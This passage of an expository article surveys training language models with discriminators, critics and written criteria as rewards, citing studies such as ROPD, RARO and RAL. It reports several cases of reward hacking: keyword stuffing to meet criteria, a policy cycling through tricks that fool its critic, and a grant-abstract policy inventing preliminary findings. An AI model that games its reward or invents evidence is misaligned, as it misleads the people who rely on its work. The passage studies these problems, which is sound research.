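A developer who can name the desired feature may not need a discriminator to teach it. Zhu and colleagues gave a failed repair a reward of −0.2 and a working one 0.1 minus its excess edit size, measured as a share of the program's tokens. The policy trained with this reward fixed 78.2% of programs with kinds of bug absent from training, with an average excess of 0.050. A policy rewarded only for correctness fixed 73.5%, with an average excess of 0.189. Zhu and colleagues' reward is always higher for a smaller working edit, whereas a discriminator favours edits of the size people make and may penalise a neater fix than a person would write.

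The variety of the stories is harder to put into a formula. A reader may enjoy any one ominous story but tire of a collection in which half are ominous. A judge that compares one pair of stories at a time cannot detect this, but a discriminator can, because it learns how often each kind of story appears. If 10% of human stories and 50% of the model's were ominous, and tone were the only difference, D for an ominous story would be 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50), or about 0.17. The policy would then gain by writing other kinds until ominous stories were no more common than in human writing. Here, matching human frequencies gives readers variety they may well want.

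But readers don't all prefer the same style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked language models and creative writing graduates to write passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers with creative writing training strongly preferred the human passages to those from models that had only received instructions and examples. College-educated general readers preferred the models' passages.

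The detector Pangram flagged 97% of these machine passages. Trained readers were less likely to prefer passages with higher detection scores, and measurable features of style, especially cliché density, accounted for 16.4% of that link. General readers did not penalise detectable text. After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, Pangram flagged only 3% of its passages, and the trained readers now preferred them to the human ones. A reward that penalised clichés could therefore track quality for trained readers but be closer to an authorship artifact for general readers, so the choice of demonstrators partly determines whose taste the policy learns.

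### Who chooses the features

Some of the values in a reward learned through a feature map come from the map's designer. In VARL's prompt for describing stories, Damani and colleagues asked whether the plot was well structured, the characters had depth and the story was original or clichéd. Gemini answered these questions by its own standards. The demonstrations determined only which answers the discriminator would reward.

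Suppose Gemini labels 40% of human stories and 20% of the policy's stories as clichéd. Being clichéd then raises the log-odds of human authorship by log(0.40/0.20) − log(0.60/0.80), or 0.98, so clichés increase the reward even though the prompt describes them as a weakness. Describing stories in terms that people care about makes the cues more meaningful, but the reward can still be higher for worse writing.

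A designer can instead give examples of what is irrelevant. Żołna and colleagues used images from before their robots had begun the task. Whenever the discriminator could tell the demonstrations' early images from the policy's at least as well as chance, they trained it to lose that ability. With this method, the designer doesn't have to list every irrelevant feature, but still has to know that the example images show nothing relevant. Żołna and colleagues doubt that generic safeguards against overfitting could replace this knowledge, and suggest that strong safeguards might make the problem worse when the irrelevant features are easier to learn than the relevant ones.

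### Turning the differences into written criteria

A discriminator's score doesn't show which differences between the texts produced it. ROPD, the method in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, bases its reward on written criteria instead. For each question, GPT-5.2 reads four of its own answers and eight from the student, then writes four to twelve criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5, that its own answers tend to meet and the student's tend to miss. GPT-5.2 then checks every student answer against the criteria without being told who wrote it, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.

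In one example, the question had no solution because an odd number can't be a multiple of 2,024. One student answer factorised the expression correctly but missed the general argument, while another made up a derivation and guessed 337. Scored on the criteria, they got 0.77 and 0.23. When a judge model gave each answer a single overall score, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

The ROPD team trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition for school students:

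| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.2% |
| Co-trained discriminator (GAD) | 27.5% |
| Criteria from student answers and one teacher answer | 47.1% |
| Criteria from the question alone | 60.8% |
| Overall score from GPT-5.2 | 62.5% |
| Criteria from student answers and four teacher answers | 65.0% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on contrasting teacher and student answers, since GPT-5.2 could judge mathematics well without doing so. With only one teacher answer, contrasting worked less well than writing criteria from the question alone. The team had expected criteria based on a single answer to include choices specific to that answer, and such criteria might penalise other valid solutions. Several demonstrations of the same task make it easier to separate what a good answer needs from how one answer happened to be written.

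An answer's resemblance to the teacher's output was also a poor guide to its correctness. On answers from students trained with ROPD, the criteria separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.90, while the teacher's log-probability had an AUROC of 0.35, which is worse than guessing. On the untrained student's answers, the AUROCs were 0.86 and 0.66, so the teacher's log-probability became misleading only as the student improved.

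ROPD's designers express their values through its prompt, which forbids criteria that reward a teacher's wording, surface style or length and asks for a heavily weighted criterion on whether the answer gives what the question requested. GPT-5.2 fills in the rest. The designers warn that a student may learn the teacher's biases as if they were rules. They found the student meeting criteria without substance, for example by stuffing in keywords, in fewer than 2% of answers.

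A criterion written in words can still describe an unimportant difference. *SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion by how much better an expert's answer meets it than the policy's answers do on average. It then trains the policy on the best criteria and collects fresh answers, so criteria the policy has learned to meet score lower and new ones can replace them. This is close to a co-trained discriminator written in English, and it can have the same weakness. In the earlier example, "uses straight quotation marks" would score 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96, while "helps the user" would score only 0.20. The method therefore depends on a language model not proposing the quotation-mark criterion.

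If it did, a person could at least read the list and cross out the criterion before training. But one of ROPD's medical criteria requires a diagnosis to list at least two alternative conditions, and a doctor would have to decide whether that is good practice for a given patient or just how GPT-5.2 tends to answer.

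## Evidence that discriminators can learn correctness and quality

Some discriminators have learned more than style from authorship labels alone. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) is an early example. A small GPT-2 policy read the start of a short story and wrote the last sentence. A discriminator built on pretrained RoBERTa learned to score the human ending above the policy's.

Wu and colleagues then tested the discriminator on the Story Cloze Test without training it for that task. Each question offers a sensible and a senseless ending to a story, both written by people. The discriminator picked the sensible one 79.1% of the time. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on human stories assigned the sensible ending a higher probability 69.6% of the time, and a RoBERTa classifier trained on examples from the test reached 92.8%.

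This is close to a same-author test, because people wrote both endings and spotting machine text doesn't help to choose between them (although people may write differently when they are trying to make no sense). Learning to recognize whether a story made sense was useful for the discriminator's training task because GPT-2 often wrote nonsense. After a story in which Ben's father dies in a car accident, a GPT-2 model with ordinary fine-tuning wrote "Ben was happy that his dad was alive." If the policy had never made such mistakes, recognizing sense would not have helped the discriminator tell its text from human text.

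Crowd workers judging logic and common sense also preferred the endings of the model trained adversarially with the reward in 60.5% of comparisons, and those of the ordinary model in 23.4%.

### RARO, a critic that reasons before it judges

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used a discriminator, which they call a critic, as the only reward for training models to reason. In their method, RARO, one model plays both roles:

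1. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and gives an answer.
2. As the critic, it reads the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, but not the policy's reasoning. It thinks the comparison through, then picks one answer or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer.
4. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 if the critic picks the expert's.
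5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights on both kinds of output together.

The tie rewards are the ones used for the mathematical tasks. Half of the critic's training comparisons come from a store of all the policy's past answers.

With these rewards, the critic's best strategy is to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% confident which answer is the expert's. Ties also make the policy's reward less noisy. Suppose the critic recognises matching answers and, when the answers differ, picks the expert's 80% of the time. A correct answer that matches the expert's then always earns 0.6, while a wrong one averages 0.2. Without ties, the correct answer would earn 0 or 1 at random. In practice, the critic came to declare a tie about 70% of the time.

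Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems, and they used only the questions and final answers. For poetry, the expert answers were about 40,000 published poems. GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each poem and later judged the model's poems against the originals.

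| Training | Countdown accuracy (1.5B parameters) | DeepMath accuracy (7B) | Poems preferred to the expert's (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, expert's answer always preferred | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The DPO baseline, which is much like SPIN, used the same authorship labels as RARO but made the model worse at DeepMath. Unlike RARO, it had no critic and trained on bare answers, so the model got no practice in reasoning.

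Cai and colleagues tested which parts of RARO mattered by removing them one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. The full method scored 41.3%. Without the critic's reasoning, accuracy was 35.9%, about the same as for SFT. The critic then always declared a tie, so every answer earned the same reward. Without the store of past answers, accuracy was 35.4%. The policy seemed to cycle through tricks that briefly fooled the critic, until the critic again defaulted to ties. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic saw one answer at a time, 38.6% without the tie option, and 39.4% with separate models for the two roles. Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the smallest of these drops could be due to chance.

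### The critic as judge of the policy's own answers

After training, Cai and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers to each question and entered them in a knockout tournament. The critic gave four verdicts on each match, and the majority decided the winner. This is a same-author test, because one policy wrote all the answers. The critic also had no expert answer to compare them with. The team ran the same tournament with other models, which presumably judged their own answers. These are the DeepMath accuracies for a single answer and for the tournament winner:

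| Model size | Untrained | RARO | Trained with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.6% → 26.9% | 41.3% → 53.6% | 50.9% → 59.7% |
| 3B | 39.4% → 49.7% | 49.1% → 57.9% | 55.8% → 67.5% |
| 7B | 44.2% → 50.8% | 57.5% → 68.4% | 66.2% → 76.9% |

On Countdown, the tournament raised RARO's accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0%, above the 71.0% that the verifier-trained model reached with a tournament. RARO's critic therefore passes the same-author test in mathematics.

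Part of the gain may come from extra attempts at the problem. In one of the paper's examples, the critic solves a double integral itself, gets π, and picks the answer that gives π. A 16-answer tournament has 15 matches with four verdicts each, which gives the model up to 60 more chances to solve the problem. A majority vote over that many attempts might do nearly as well.

The tournament helped much less with poetry. The share of poems that GPT-5 chose over the expert's rose from 7.8% to 8.2% for the smallest model and from 17.2% to 21.9% for the middle one, and stayed at 25.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training against the critic improved the poems as judged by GPT-5, but the final critic was not much use for choosing among them.

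### Why RARO gained accuracy when VARL's discriminator did not

When Damani and colleagues trained a policy on VARL's discriminator alone, it did not fix more bugs or make meaningful progress on their Countdown-like number puzzle.

Their discriminator output a score without written reasoning, so to recognise a working bug fix, it had to work out in a single pass what the program would do. It also saw only one response at a time. RARO's critic could work through the arithmetic step by step and compare the response with an expert answer.

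The demonstrations also differed. In VARL's puzzle, 10% of them cheated, whereas Cai and colleagues discarded the Countdown puzzles that GPT-5 couldn't solve, and DeepMath supplies reference answers. A wrong answer was therefore almost certainly the policy's, which made the authorship label almost a correctness label, and a bare number or formula leaves little room for style. Suppose the expert is always right, the policy is right 44% of the time, and correct answers all look alike. The ideal discriminator then gives D = 0 to a wrong answer and 1/(1 + 0.44), or 0.69, to a correct one. Wrong answers still get zero if the policy improves to 99%, so this reward doesn't make a good policy worse.

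Later work makes the critic's reasoning and the paired answer look less important. In RAL, the method of Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, a judge reads one answer and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability of A is the policy's only reward. The judge can be much larger than the policy:

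| Task | SFT | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% |
| Number puzzle with editable tests | 44.9% | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) | 85.8% |
| Chemical formula from a text code for a molecule | 94.5% | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) | 67.9% |

VARL's discriminator failed on the number puzzle when used alone. RAL's runs were longer than the verifier runs, up to 4,000 steps on this puzzle, and plain SFT beat every other method on the chemistry task. Still, an authorship label was enough to train policies about as accurate as those trained with a verifier.

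RARO may have needed a reasoning critic because of how it turns verdicts into rewards. If its critic is never more than 55% confident, the critic's best strategy is to call every comparison a tie, which gives the policy no training signal. RAL's judge, by contrast, can give one answer a 48% probability of being a reference and another 45%, which is enough to rank them.

It is less obvious how a judge that can't reason recognises the correct product of two four-digit numbers. Bou and colleagues found that the judge gave higher scores to answers closer to the correct product, and that this tendency was stronger in larger judges. A judge could learn roughly how large a product should be, or what its last digit should be, without computing it exactly. It also trains on the correct answer to every prompt, so it may memorise some answers if prompts recur.

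### Whether the labels teach or only elicit

These critics may have learned little about correctness from the labels. Training may instead have brought out an ability to judge answers that their underlying models already had.

Wu and colleagues' control experiment supports this reading. A discriminator trained from random weights instead of pretrained ones was 51.2% accurate on the Story Cloze Test, barely better than guessing. Both discriminators learned from the same authorship labels, so the knowledge of which endings make sense must have come mostly from pretraining.

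In RARO, the critic judges correctness partly because it is instructed to. For mathematics problems, it is prompted to determine which answer "is correct", not who wrote it. Authorship is used only to decide whether to reward the critic. A model that can already check arithmetic therefore has a good strategy from the start of training.

The tournament results suggest that training the critic mattered most for the smallest model. At 1.5 billion parameters, the tournament raised RARO's DeepMath accuracy by 12 points and slightly lowered the untrained model's. At 3 billion, the untrained model gained 10 points and RARO gained 9. Models trained with a verifier gained 9 to 12 points without being trained as critics. The gains depend partly on how often the 16 answers include a correct one, so they don't measure judgement alone.

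In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on text simulations of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. At each step, the model saw an expert's action and one from its own initial policy, in random order. It wrote out its reasoning and earned a reward only for choosing the expert's action. Adding this stage before ordinary reinforcement learning improved results by about four points on average across the three environments. Models that had only this training also got the highest average score among those compared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, which test mathematics and advanced science. Simulated shopping can't have taught them much mathematics, so the training probably strengthened a general habit of checking alternatives.

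A reward is just as useful when it elicits knowledge the model already has. If an authorship label gets a model to apply what it knows about correct proofs, the policy learns to write correct proofs. However, the standard then comes from pretraining and the critic's instructions, and the demonstrations mainly confirm that following it earns reward. This approach works when the demonstrators meet a standard the model already understands. Its success there is much weaker evidence that a discriminator could learn values peculiar to its demonstrators.

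### Inspecting learned rewards

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a critic to score whole worked solutions to school mathematics problems. When the labels only marked each solution as the expert's or the policy's, the learned reward correlated more strongly with format (0.28) than with correctness (0.18).

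They then labeled policy solutions that reached the expert's final answer as positive examples, which raised the correlation with correctness to 0.47 and the policy's accuracy from 31% to 56%. Next they corrupted expert solutions, for instance by flipping a plus sign or altering a number, and added them as negative examples. These kept the expert's style but contained errors. The correlation with correctness rose to 0.54, and the correlation with format fell to 0.11.

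Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as verifier-free, but the expert's final answer in these problems is the correct one, so comparing answers with it works much like using a verifier. Their other results therefore show what a critic can learn with that help. Using the reward to pick the best of 16 solutions beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The reward could also locate mistakes. When they planted a single error in a correct solution, one critic's reward dropped most sharply within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The critic had trained on solutions corrupted with the same kinds of errors, which probably made the planted ones easier to find.

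A difference in the critics' inputs may help explain why the result with plain labels was weak even though RARO succeeded. Fanconi and colleagues' critic received the full reasoning, which contains many stylistic cues, while RARO's received only final answers.

Wulfmeier and colleagues used a non-adversarial method that derives a reward from the model's own estimates of future reward. They compared each response's total reward with the task's usual score and found a rank correlation of 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and only 0.17 for mathematics. Rewards from ordinary likelihood training had correlations near zero on all three.

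The scores for summaries and translations (ROUGE-1 and BLEU) count words and phrases shared with a reference text. The correlation was therefore strongest where the score measured resemblance to a demonstration and weakest where it measured correctness. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the correlation was weak for mathematics because accuracy depends only on the final number, so most of the response has no effect on the score.

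### Poems and grant proposals

In open-ended writing, it is harder to tell what a critic has learned. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily extract a compact, stable set of criteria from RARO's critic, even though it explains its verdicts in words, and that it may prefer very different answers at different points in training. During poetry training, the rewards and the validation score fluctuated, and it is unclear whether this reflects several equally good styles or harmful instability. The published poems stayed the same throughout, so if the critic's preferences keep changing, they can't accurately reflect what the poets valued.

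The explanations don't always help either. One verdict on two poems about death and the Titanic describes the first as an "abstractus timeframe-filled poem" and favors the second without a clear reason.

Bou and colleagues' hardest task was to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health, given only its title. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. Biomedical researchers then tried to pick out the generated abstract from a pair in which the other was real. They were wrong 55% of the time with the trained policy's abstracts, compared with 44% before the policy was trained and 21% to 37% for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Five language models were wrong less often, 35% of the time, up from at most 4% before the policy was trained.

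The abstracts also seemed to improve in substance, in ways a reviewer would want. In the examples that Bou and colleagues inspected, later abstracts proposed a hypothesis, set out aims that would test it and planned experiments to rule out other explanations.

But the later abstracts also based their hypotheses on preliminary findings, which the policy must have made up, because it was given only a title. Real applicants report such findings because they have done the experiments, and few would endorse inventing them. The judge had no way to tell invented findings from real ones, so it could reward a convincing invention as readily as a real result. As a next step, Bou and colleagues propose giving both the policy and the judge actual research results.
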